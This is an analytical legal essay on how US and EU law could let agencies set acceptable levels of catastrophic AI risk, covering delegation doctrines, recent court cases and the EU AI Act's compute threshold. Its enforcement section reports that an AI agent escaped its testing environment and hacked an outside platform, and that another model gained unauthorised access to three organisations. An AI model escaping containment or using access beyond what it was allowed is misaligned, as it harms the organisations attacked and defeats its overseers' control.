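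The second stage would be the hardest to defend in court. The developer would challenge the estimate of 1%, and the EPA's defeat over methylene chloride shows how closely judges may examine such an estimate even when costs are irrelevant to it. Congress could reduce that difficulty by shifting the burden of proof, as Stevens noted it had done for some toxic substances by requiring opponents of a rule to prove the substance safe. If an AI statute did the same, a developer that could not show its model was within the limit would have to keep it off the market.

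## What US courts require when Congress delegates

A developer that objects to an AI rule can dispute the agency's evidence, but it can also argue that Congress had no right to give the agency the decision, that Congress never did so, or that the agency misread the statute. These last three arguments affect how much of the judgment about acceptable risk Congress can safely leave to others.

Two invented clauses show how much the wording matters. The safety clause reads, "the agency shall ensure AI is safe." The probability clause reads, "the agency shall by rule set the maximum yearly probability of an incident killing more than 50 people, considering X and Y," where X and Y are factors Congress would name, such as the expected benefits of AI and the uncertainty of the evidence. Neither clause fixes how much risk to accept, so both leave that value judgment to the agency.

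### Whether Congress may give the decision away

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not pass that power on. It may still let others use discretion in carrying out its laws if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from *J. W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president adjust import duties to equalise the costs of producing goods at home and abroad. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed the law.

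The Supreme Court has struck down only two delegations by Congress for giving too little guidance, both in 1935. One let the president ban the transport of certain petroleum products without any criterion for when to do so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for industries, guided by little more than a general aim of reviving the economy.

The closest precedent for letting an agency set a risk tolerance is *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to limit common air pollutants to the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the agency tightened its limits on ozone and fine particles. As with carcinogens, it knew of no completely safe level for either. A federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had no principle for deciding how much harm was too much. The Supreme Court reversed.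 Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court had never required a statute to supply a criterion for how much harm is too much, and he read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary. Under current law, Congress may therefore let an agency choose the tolerance.

Industry groups in the same case wanted the EPA to consider costs. Scalia refused because the section told the agency to protect health and did not mention cost, although other parts of the Act did. He wrote that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), by contrast, the Court held that the EPA had to consider cost because the Act let it regulate power plants where "appropriate and necessary". If X and Y in the probability clause left out the cost of safeguards, a court might well forbid the agency to consider it.

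Some justices have wanted a stricter rule. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a law that let the attorney general decide how registration requirements would apply to sex offenders convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld the law, but Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. Gorsuch would have required Congress to make the policy decisions itself whenever it regulates private conduct. Others could then fill in details or find the facts on which the law depends.

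Both invented clauses would be vulnerable under that approach, because how much catastrophic risk to tolerate is clearly a policy decision. A statute that capped the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 and required an agency to determine which models met the cap would be more likely to survive. The agency would still have to decide how cautious to be when experts disagreed, but it could present that decision as fact-finding.

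Gorsuch's approach has not become law. In *Consumers' Research*, six justices, including Roberts, kept the intelligible principle test. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay for it at a rate set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In early 2022, the rate was 25.2% of the company revenue that the FCC counts. The statute contains no cap and requires the FCC to collect what is "sufficient". The challengers argued that Congress had to supply a number.

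Kagan answered that a numerical limit can be meaningless. If Congress let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, the agency could still do as it liked. The word "sufficient" set a real ceiling, because other provisions defined whom the fund served and limited it to services that were essential, affordable and already common. Someone asked to order sufficient food for five people, she wrote, has not followed instructions if 500 boxes of pizza arrive. A cap on AI risk could be as meaningless as the $5 trillion limit if, for example, it set the maximum yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 2, which would restrain almost nobody.

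The challengers also objected that the statute described the service as an "evolving level", which the FCC would revise as technology advanced. Kagan thought this nearly inevitable, since a programme tied to landlines would have become obsolete. The FCC could change what it funded because the criteria for funding stayed the same. An AI agency could presumably tighten or loosen a risk tolerance if the statute's criteria for setting it also stayed the same.

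The safety clause would probably pass this test. The Supreme Court has upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates, which are no more precise than "safe". In 2023 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld OSHA's power to set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, though one of the three judges dissented, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But judges interpret such phrases using the rest of the statute, and the Supreme Court expects more guidance from Congress when a power affects the national economy than when it covers a narrow technical matter. A one-line law that defined neither AI nor the harms to prevent would be uncomfortably close to the codes the Court struck down in 1935.

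The probability clause gives the agency less guidance in one respect, though it looks more exact. It specifies what to measure but not whether the number should be low. An agency that had considered the benefits and the uncertainty could choose 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion, and a court would struggle to tell whether either broke the law. If the statute also stated a purpose, such as protecting the public from catastrophe, judges could compare the number with that purpose.

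Three justices, Gorsuch, Thomas and Samuel Alito, dissented in *Consumers' Research*. Brett Kavanaugh joined the majority but added two qualifications that bear on AI. He thought the doctrine should restrict delegation even less in national security and foreign policy. He also thought it might need to be stricter for agencies whose heads the president cannot freely remove, perhaps by requiring Congress to approve their rules first.

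A separate line of cases limits what private bodies can decide, which affects proposals to have licensed private assessors judge developers' risk controls. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set minimum wages and maximum hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which boards of coal companies proposed prices and an agency approved, rejected or changed them. The Court also accepted the private administrator of the FCC's fund because the administrator's projections take effect only if the agency approves them, regardless of how often it does. An AI law could therefore let a private assessor recommend that a model stay off the market, but making the assessor's refusal final would carry a greater legal risk.

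### Whether Congress clearly handed over this decision

Even when Congress is allowed to delegate a decision, judges can doubt that it did. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance has to show that Congress clearly granted it, and a plausible reading of broad statutory language is not enough.

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked an OSHA order that large employers make their workers get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take regular tests. The order affected 84 million people. OSHA had issued it under the same statute as its benzene and cotton dust limits, which calls for "safe and healthful working conditions". The Court reasoned that people could catch the disease anywhere, and that in half a century OSHA had never claimed such a power over a general public health risk.

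*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the EPA's power to require the "best system of emission reduction" at power plants. The agency had concluded that the best system included shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Court accepted that the phrase could be read that way, but did not believe Congress had meant to let the EPA restructure a national industry.

The Supreme Court decided the doctrine's largest case in February 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country, citing the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency caused by a foreign threat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026), the Court held that IEEPA does not authorise any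 tariffs.

The votes in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) show how unsettled the major questions doctrine is. Six justices ruled against the president, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito accepted the doctrine but dissented, because they thought that IEEPA was clear enough and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Six justices therefore accept some version of the doctrine, but they split evenly over the tariffs.

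Barrett and Gorsuch also disagree about what the doctrine is. Barrett had earlier compared it to a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. If the sitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, most people would think she had exceeded her instructions. Barrett thinks this is how people understand language in context, and a statute's context includes the fact that Congress usually makes the big decisions. Gorsuch replies that the trip plainly was fun. In his view, a separate principle rules it out, because anyone using borrowed power needs specific permission for extraordinary acts. Barrett would accept "less obvious" signs that Congress meant to delegate, so a drafter who wants both votes has to meet Gorsuch's stricter standard.

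#### Halting a frontier model under an old statute

President Trump called the existing powers over AI companies adequate. If those powers had to come from statutes written before frontier AI existed, an order to stop a model would face serious difficulty. Gorsuch's opinion in the tariff case discusses four clues that a claim of power goes too far: the government finds a new power in an old law, officials have not read the law that way before, the action lies outside their expertise, or the wording is oblique. He adds that broad or general wording does not help the government either.

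If OSHA ordered a company to shut down a model because it might help someone start a pandemic, nearly every clue would count against the agency. The vaccine case would be a direct precedent, since a pandemic threatens people wherever they are, not only at work. The Defense Production Act of 1950 would also be a poor fit. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models, but its main purpose is to get goods made for national defence, and an order to stop a product would do the opposite.

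IEEPA offers a somewhat better argument, because Congress did include the power to "prohibit" certain transactions. But the threat must come mostly from abroad, and the property must involve a foreign interest. A president might use the Act to keep a dangerous foreign model out of the country. Stopping an American company from running its own model would be much harder to justify, and Roberts rejected the idea that emergencies are exempt from the doctrine. National security might still help, because the three dissenters would exempt foreign affairs and Gorsuch would relax the doctrine where the president has constitutional powers of his own.

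The size of the order would also matter. The power to stop one model after a failed test resembles the FAA's power to ground one type of aircraft, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. A ban on every model above some level of capability would look more like the attempt to move the country off coal. No fixed line separates the two. Roberts listed earlier major questions cases with stakes ranging from billions of dollars in compliance costs to $430 billion in student debt. But he also considered everything the president's reading of IEEPA would permit, so a court might reject a very broad claim of power even if the first order under it were modest.

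#### Halting a frontier model under a new one

A new AI statute would remove several of these problems. The agency would not be finding a power in an old law, and AI would be within the agency's field. Halting a model might still be a major question, but that would matter less because the doctrine requires only clear authority, which Congress could provide.

The safety clause does not clearly authorize an agency to ban a whole class of AI products, because "ensure AI is safe" is hardly more specific than "safe and healthful working conditions". A developer would argue that an agency can promote safety through testing, warnings and incident reports, and that Congress would have mentioned a power to ban a whole class of products. The agency could fairly reply that a law about AI safety must cover unsafe AI, but the EPA lost in *West Virginia* even though regulating power plant emissions was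 its ordinary work.

The probability clause has a different gap. It assigns the choice of a number to the agency in plain words, but it attaches no consequence to exceeding that number. IEEPA contains nine verbs for what a president may do to imports, and the U.S. Supreme Court found it significant that none of them referred to taxing. By the same reasoning, a court could uphold an agency's limit of 1 in 100,000 and strike down its order against a model that exceeded it. Congress could close the gap by adding a sentence that allows the agency to prohibit the training, release or continued operation of such a model. The sentence would not need particular wording. Gorsuch denies that the doctrine requires "magic words", and in the tariff case he would have accepted "tax on imported goods" as readily as "tariff".

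### Who decides what the words mean

Even when an agency clearly has a power, people will argue about the wording of the statute. The probability clause covers an "incident" that kills more than 50 people. If criminals use a model to attack ten hospitals over three months and six patients die at each, that could be one incident with 60 deaths or ten incidents that the clause doesn't cover.

From 1984 to 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations of Law* (2024) explains. The D.C. Circuit relied on this doctrine in 2008 when it let the EPA accept cancer risks above 1 in a million.

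At the oral argument over whether to abandon *Chevron*, Justice Kagan asked the lawyers to imagine that Congress had passed an AI law. She said the law would inevitably have gaps, since Congress could hardly see a week ahead on the subject, and asked whether Congress would want a court or an agency to fill them when the normal methods of interpretation ran out. She plainly thought Congress would want an agency to do it, because judges know little about AI.

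In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case about whether fishing companies had to pay for observers on their boats, Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that every statute has a single best meaning, which judges must find. He reasoned that ambiguity does not show that Congress wanted an agency to choose the meaning, because Congress may have overlooked the question or failed to agree on an answer. On expertise, he wrote that courts have always handled technical statutes with help from the parties. An agency's view can persuade judges, particularly when it rests on facts the agency knows well, but it cannot bind them.

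That answers part of Kagan's point. A judge can use expert evidence and the statute's language and purpose to decide whether ten linked attacks make one incident. How much help a model must give a novice before it counts as dangerous is closer to a policy question. If Congress set that threshold with an undefined word, a judge would have to treat it as having one right answer.

Congress can avoid this by explicitly giving the agency discretion. Roberts described statutes that tell an agency to define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, and others that use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". One of his examples is a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations. When Congress delegates this way, a court checks that the agency stayed within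 its boundaries and reasoned properly, but does not substitute its own definition. Courts also review agencies' factual findings and policy choices deferentially under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs most challenges to agencies.

The probability clause meets these requirements well because it tells the agency to set a number by rule. The agency can therefore choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and a developer challenging that choice would have to show that it was unreasonable or ignored X or Y. Only the undefined words are vulnerable to challenge. Adding "as the agency defines by rule" after "incident" would protect the agency's answer about the hospitals, as long as that answer was reasonable.

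The safety clause is more vulnerable in court because "safe" might be read in two ways. A court could treat it as a flexible term that leaves the level of risk to the agency. It could also settle on a single best meaning, as the justices did in the workplace benzene case when they found that the statute covered only significant risks. A judge, rather than Congress or the agency, would then have set the outer limit of acceptable AI risk. If the evidence later changed, the agency could not change that limit, and Congress would have to amend the law.

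#### Late challenges

A federal rule can still face legal challenges years after it takes effect. Challengers generally have six years to sue, and many courts used to count from the date the agency issued the rule. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the period starts when the rule first injures the challenger. The Court allowed Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, to contest a 2011 rule on debit card fees. A developer founded in 2035 could likewise challenge an AI risk limit issued in 2028.

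Congress can write a shorter deadline into a statute, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which generally gives challengers 60 days. But in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Court ruled that such a deadline did not stop a trial judge from deciding, in a later lawsuit between private parties, that the agency had misread the law. To prevent such challenges, Congress has to bar them expressly. Doing so would give developers more certainty about the limit they had to meet, but it would also keep a mistaken limit in place longer.

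### How much the recent cases have changed

Commentators mostly agree that the nondelegation doctrine remains weak. The Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and says that observers had expected a change after *Gundy*, in which four justices signalled support for reviving it. *Constitutional Continuity in a Time of Change*, in The Regulatory Review, describes Kagan's opinion in the case as a "ringing reaffirmation" of the old precedents. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog notes that the Court has not struck down a statutory delegation under the intelligible principle test in some 90 years. The Cato Institute, which favours a stronger doctrine, stresses that no precedent prevents the Court from doing so in future. That is true, but the Court would be unlikely to start with a statute that states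 its purpose and lists factors for the agency to consider.

The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024) read *Loper Bright* as confirmation that the Court means to limit agencies' power to protect health and safety. Justice Kavanaugh draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same cases. He thinks the end of *Chevron* deference and the rise of the major questions doctrine have eased many of the worries about broad delegation, so the Court has less need to restrict what Congress may delegate.

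The underlying dispute is about which mistake is easier to correct. Gorsuch argues that if a court wrongly finds that Congress gave a power away, Congress can rarely get it back, because a president who wants to keep the power can veto the repeal. Kagan has argued in earlier dissents that Congress delegates broadly on purpose, because members know they cannot foresee what an agency will need to do. If a court wrongly denies a power, Congress has to pass a new law to restore it, and the Senate's failure to agree on an AI bill in September 2026 suggests that could take a long time. The two mistakes may be about equally bad for most regulation, but wrongly denying a power could be more dangerous when a model could cause a catastrophe within months, before Congress passes a new law.

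Lower court decisions suggest that the change is real but that its effect depends heavily on how Congress wrote the statute. The clearest loss for an agency came in January 2025, when the Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The FCC had changed broadband's legal category several times, and courts applying *Chevron* had upheld both classifications. The Sixth Circuit decided for itself which was right. In August 2025 a federal judge in North Dakota ruled for Corner Post and threw out the 14-year-old rule on debit card fees, though he left it in force during an appeal. Both courts found that the agency before them had departed from the best reading of the statute.

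Agencies have done better in court where Congress expressly gave them the choice. A few months after *Loper Bright*, the Fifth Circuit, which often rules against regulators, upheld the Labor Department's power to set a minimum salary for workers exempt from overtime pay. Congress had told the department to "define and delimit" the exemption. The Supreme Court stressed in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that judges owe substantial deference to an agency's fact-dependent choices, in that case about how much an environmental study of a railway had to cover.

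In September 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled against the EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride because it found the agency's risk assessment unsound, even though the agency's authority was clear. An agency acting under the probability clause would have a strong argument that it could choose a numerical limit, but it would still have to defend its estimate that a particular model exceeded that limit.

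## How the EU AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold

The European Union's treaties explicitly require the legislature to decide the essential elements of a law itself and allow it to delegate only the rest. The US Constitution doesn't mention delegation, so American judges have to infer the limits on it.

The EU legislature consists of the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws to them and enforces some of the laws they pass. In the AI Act of 2024, Parliament and the Council wrote a numerical coverage threshold for frontier models into the statute and told the Commission to keep it up to date. The Act does not specify how much catastrophic risk models above the threshold may pose.

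### What the legislature fixed

Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread widely and must significantly affect the EU market, either because many people use the models or because the models could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than catastrophic risk, since it could include large-scale manipulation of voters as well as a pandemic.

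High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition when its competitors improve, even if it is as dangerous as before.

Officials need something easier to apply than that definition, so the Act adds a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* text presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

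A company can contest the presumption under Article 52 by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) states that the argument must be based on the model's capabilities. This is difficult for a company that notifies the Commission before training, because it has no model to test yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that such a company could compare its planned model with existing ones.

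The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it.

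Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Through a delegated act, the Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law. The word "shall" makes updating a duty, but the Commission largely judges for itself when an update is necessary. The stated purpose also limits its reasons for making one. It could raise the threshold because the most advanced models had become much larger, or lower it because better algorithms needed less computation. Raising it only because the Commission had too few staff to examine every model would be harder to defend.

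### From a draft to a binding number

Suppose the Commission wants to raise the threshold to 10^26. Its officials draft a delegated act and, as *Article 97* requires, consult experts chosen by each member state. The Commission usually invites public comments on the draft for four weeks. It then adopts the act, say on 1 February 2027, and immediately notifies Parliament and the Council.

Parliament and the Council each have three months to object. If neither does, the new threshold takes effect in early May. Either can extend the period by another three months, to early August, and the act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object. Either can block the act on its own, but neither can amend it. To block it, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, not just of those voting, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of countries' populations.

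Parliament is treated as consenting to a new threshold unless it objects by the deadline, so members who fear blame for the threshold can let it through without voting on it. Members who oppose it have to assemble a majority before then.

The Commission's power to adjust the threshold lasts five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, and the power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Either can revoke the power at any time, but earlier delegated acts stay in force.

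Parliament can revoke the Commission's power to adjust the threshold without the agreement of the Commission or the Council. It therefore doesn't face the obstacle that worried Justice Gorsuch in the United States, where the president can veto a bill that takes back power Congress has delegated. Congress once gave itself similar control over executive decisions, but the Supreme Court struck down that arrangement in 1983.

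### Whether a risk tolerance is an essential element

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves the "essential elements" of an area for legislation. It also requires the legislature to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of any power it delegates. These limits are meant to ensure that people who answer to voters make the main political choices.

The EU's Court of Justice explained the distinction in 2012, in a case about patrols at sea borders. The Council had used its power to adopt supplementary measures to make rules letting border guards stop and board ships and take the people on them to other countries. The court annulled the rules, holding that they could seriously interfere with people's fundamental rights and that they required weighing conflicting interests, a political choice that only the legislature could make.

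A tolerance for the risk of AI catastrophe seems to fit that description closely, since choosing it means weighing possible deaths against the technology's benefits. If the Act had simply told the Commission to set an acceptable yearly probability of disaster, a company or a member state could have argued that the legislature had delegated an essential element. Formally, EU law is stricter here than American law, which allows Congress to let an agency decide how much harm is acceptable.

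A dispute over pesticides suggests how the EU could divide the task of setting acceptable AI risk between its legislature and the Commission. The legislature had decided that, with narrow exceptions, farmers should not use pesticides that disrupt human hormones, and it left the Commission to write scientific criteria for identifying them. In 2017 Parliament blocked the Commission's draft criteria because they exempted some pesticides designed to disrupt the hormones of pests, which Parliament considered a change to an essential element of the law. By analogy, the legislature could set a tolerance for AI catastrophe and let the Commission decide which test results would exceed it.

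Even the Commission's choice of test can exceed its powers. The Commission once required manufacturers to measure the energy efficiency of vacuum cleaners with an empty dust container, and Dyson sued. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that the legislature had wanted labels to show energy use under conditions as close as possible to real ones, and that this was an essential element of the law, which the Commission could not disregard. An AI test that omitted determined attempts to bypass a model's safeguards might face a similar objection if the statute promised protection against misuse.

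Changing the compute threshold is legally safer, because the Act expressly gives the Commission that power and the number does not determine how much risk is acceptable. But a threshold high enough to exempt every model would in practice abolish the systemic-risk rules, and the Commission could hardly call that a non-essential change.

### Companies propose the tolerance

Article 55 requires developers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a voluntary code on how to comply. In the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask each signatory to write its own criteria for accepting systemic risk.

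A signatory divides each main risk into measurable tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The signatory explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that approach is adequate. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

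For example, a company might place a model in its third tier if the model could guide a novice through every step of making a known virus. It might accept such a model only if testers failed to bypass its safeguards in 99 of every 100 attempts. Another company might require only 90. Both would send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the Office could question their justifications. The code contains no common figure that the Office could use to judge which company was right.

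The criteria do not bind the Commission. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), only official technical standards create a legal presumption that a company has complied. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model itself. If it has serious concerns, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It would then be deciding that a particular level of risk was too high.

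A risk tolerance can therefore develop through company documents and individual enforcement decisions without Parliament or the Council considering it. If the Commission instead announced a single probability for every developer in a delegated act, the choice would be more transparent but also more open to challenge under Article 290.

### An outdated number and an uncertain list of models

No delegated act appears to have changed the threshold by early December 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission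 had not committed to one. The threshold in the official text was still 10^25 on 27 July.

The legislators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023. Erben and colleagues estimate that the computation used to train the largest models grows four- to five-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 64- to 125-fold in the three years after the agreement. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had already taken about 4 × 10^25 operations to train.

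Nobody seems to have published an official count of models above the threshold. Bertuzzi wrote that "tens of models" were likely to pass it within months. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives a second-hand count of more than 30, while an earlier Tech Jacks Solutions post (2026) gives 12 "notable" models in April. The lower count may be based on a narrower definition, and neither is strong evidence. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 were very uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models.

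Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, the figure California and New York use. They argue that the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Joint Research Centre published the study, but the study's recommendations are not the Commission's position.

They also want the enforcement authority to review the threshold twice a year. That would fit poorly with the procedure for delegated acts. If Parliament or the Council used the full six months to consider each change, the next review would be due just as the last change took effect. As an alternative, they discuss a formula that keeps the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then adjust automatically, but planning would be harder and leading companies would have a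 reason to manipulate what they disclose about their training.

Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to find the most advanced models should rise as they grow, but one meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability may have to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Erben and colleagues favour the first purpose, which fits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities. That purpose is less suited to catastrophic risk, because a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a more powerful one appears. Society may adapt, for example by using newer models for defence, but a regulator would have to check that it had done so.

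### Compute as a measure of danger

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the Act for relying on "unidimensional quantitative thresholds". It sees this as a shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a particular technology works.

The technical objection is that the link between training compute and ability has weakened. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question. They can also train it on another model's output, and someone then has to decide whether the other model's computation counts. Erben and colleagues concede that compute thresholds would fail as an early warning if extra training that used little compute could keep making an existing model much more capable, because the model's total compute would barely rise. In 2025 they saw no evidence that this had happened.

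Any rule about which computation counts also gives companies a reason to design around it. Even without evasion, the total is an estimate. One method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of training and the share of that speed actually achieved. Another uses a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues report that the chip-based and formula-based methods usually agree to within a factor of two. A difference of that size hardly matters for a model far above the threshold, but a model near it could fall below by one method (0.7 × 10^25) and above by the other (1.4 × 10^25).

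Erben and colleagues defend compute mainly as a better way to decide whom to examine than the alternatives. A company knows its compute figure before it has a model to test, and outsiders can check that figure against the company's hardware without seeing how the model works. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares developers with small budgets. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting users as well. User numbers account for harms that depend on wide adoption, but they aren't available early enough to warn of a dangerous model before release, and one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

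The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, so the Act does not rely on compute alone. Defenders of the Act can cite this power, which helps if the Commission learns about the model in time. But the developer of such a model has no duty to notify the Commission, so a model with dangerous abilities could reach the public before officials examine it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

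The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The threshold helped determine which developers received these additional questions, so it affected enforcement from the start.

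Two incidents that summer were the first serious test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office demanded information after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had already said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

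*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If a model escaped during development, its maker could argue that the rules did not yet apply to it, however much computation was used to train it.

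In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices. It was still assessing their replies in early December, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). None of these reports describes a fine or a recall. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urged the EU to use its full powers. The signatories warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as compute use.

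### The legislature reopens its own law

Parliament and the Council can also change the Act directly, as they did in 2026. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, in November 2025. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July, less than eight months later, and took effect on 27 July.

The Omnibus mainly delayed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Many of those rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, six days after the amendments took effect. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, and the rules for AI safety components in regulated products to August 2028. The European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies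 would use to comply, so if the original date had been kept, companies would have had little official guidance on how to meet their duties.

Besides loosening the law, the legislators banned AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave the Commission a new power to adopt delegated acts that prevent overlap with product safety laws. Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on schedule.

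The episode weakens the argument that only an executive body can update an AI law quickly. After the Commission drafts a delegated act, the wait for objections can last six months, so the Omnibus was not much slower. But the legislators faced an imminent deadline that many companies wanted to postpone, and a change to the compute threshold might not get the same attention. Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold in the same regulation, but they left it at 10^25.

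## Whether rulemaking can keep pace with frontier AI

The European Parliament and the Council passed the Digital Omnibus in under eight months. US agencies usually take years to write an important rule, even though flexibility is one of the main reasons Congress delegates to them. If frontier models improve quickly enough, a rule could be out of date by the time it takes effect.

### The steps of a significant rule

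Laws and presidential orders have added several steps to the basic notice-and-comment procedure. In one, a White House office reviews significant rules, including those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year and those that raise novel legal or policy issues. A limit on AI risk would probably qualify on both grounds. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) describes the process and gives some of the times below.

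| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Study the problem and decide to regulate | No fixed length, but sometimes a major part of the whole |
| Draft the proposal and analyse its effects | From the start of the rulemaking to the published proposal, 11 months for a rule on human space flight and 21 months for one on air tours |
| White House review of the draft proposal | Generally up to 90 days |
| Public comment | Usually 30 to 60 days |
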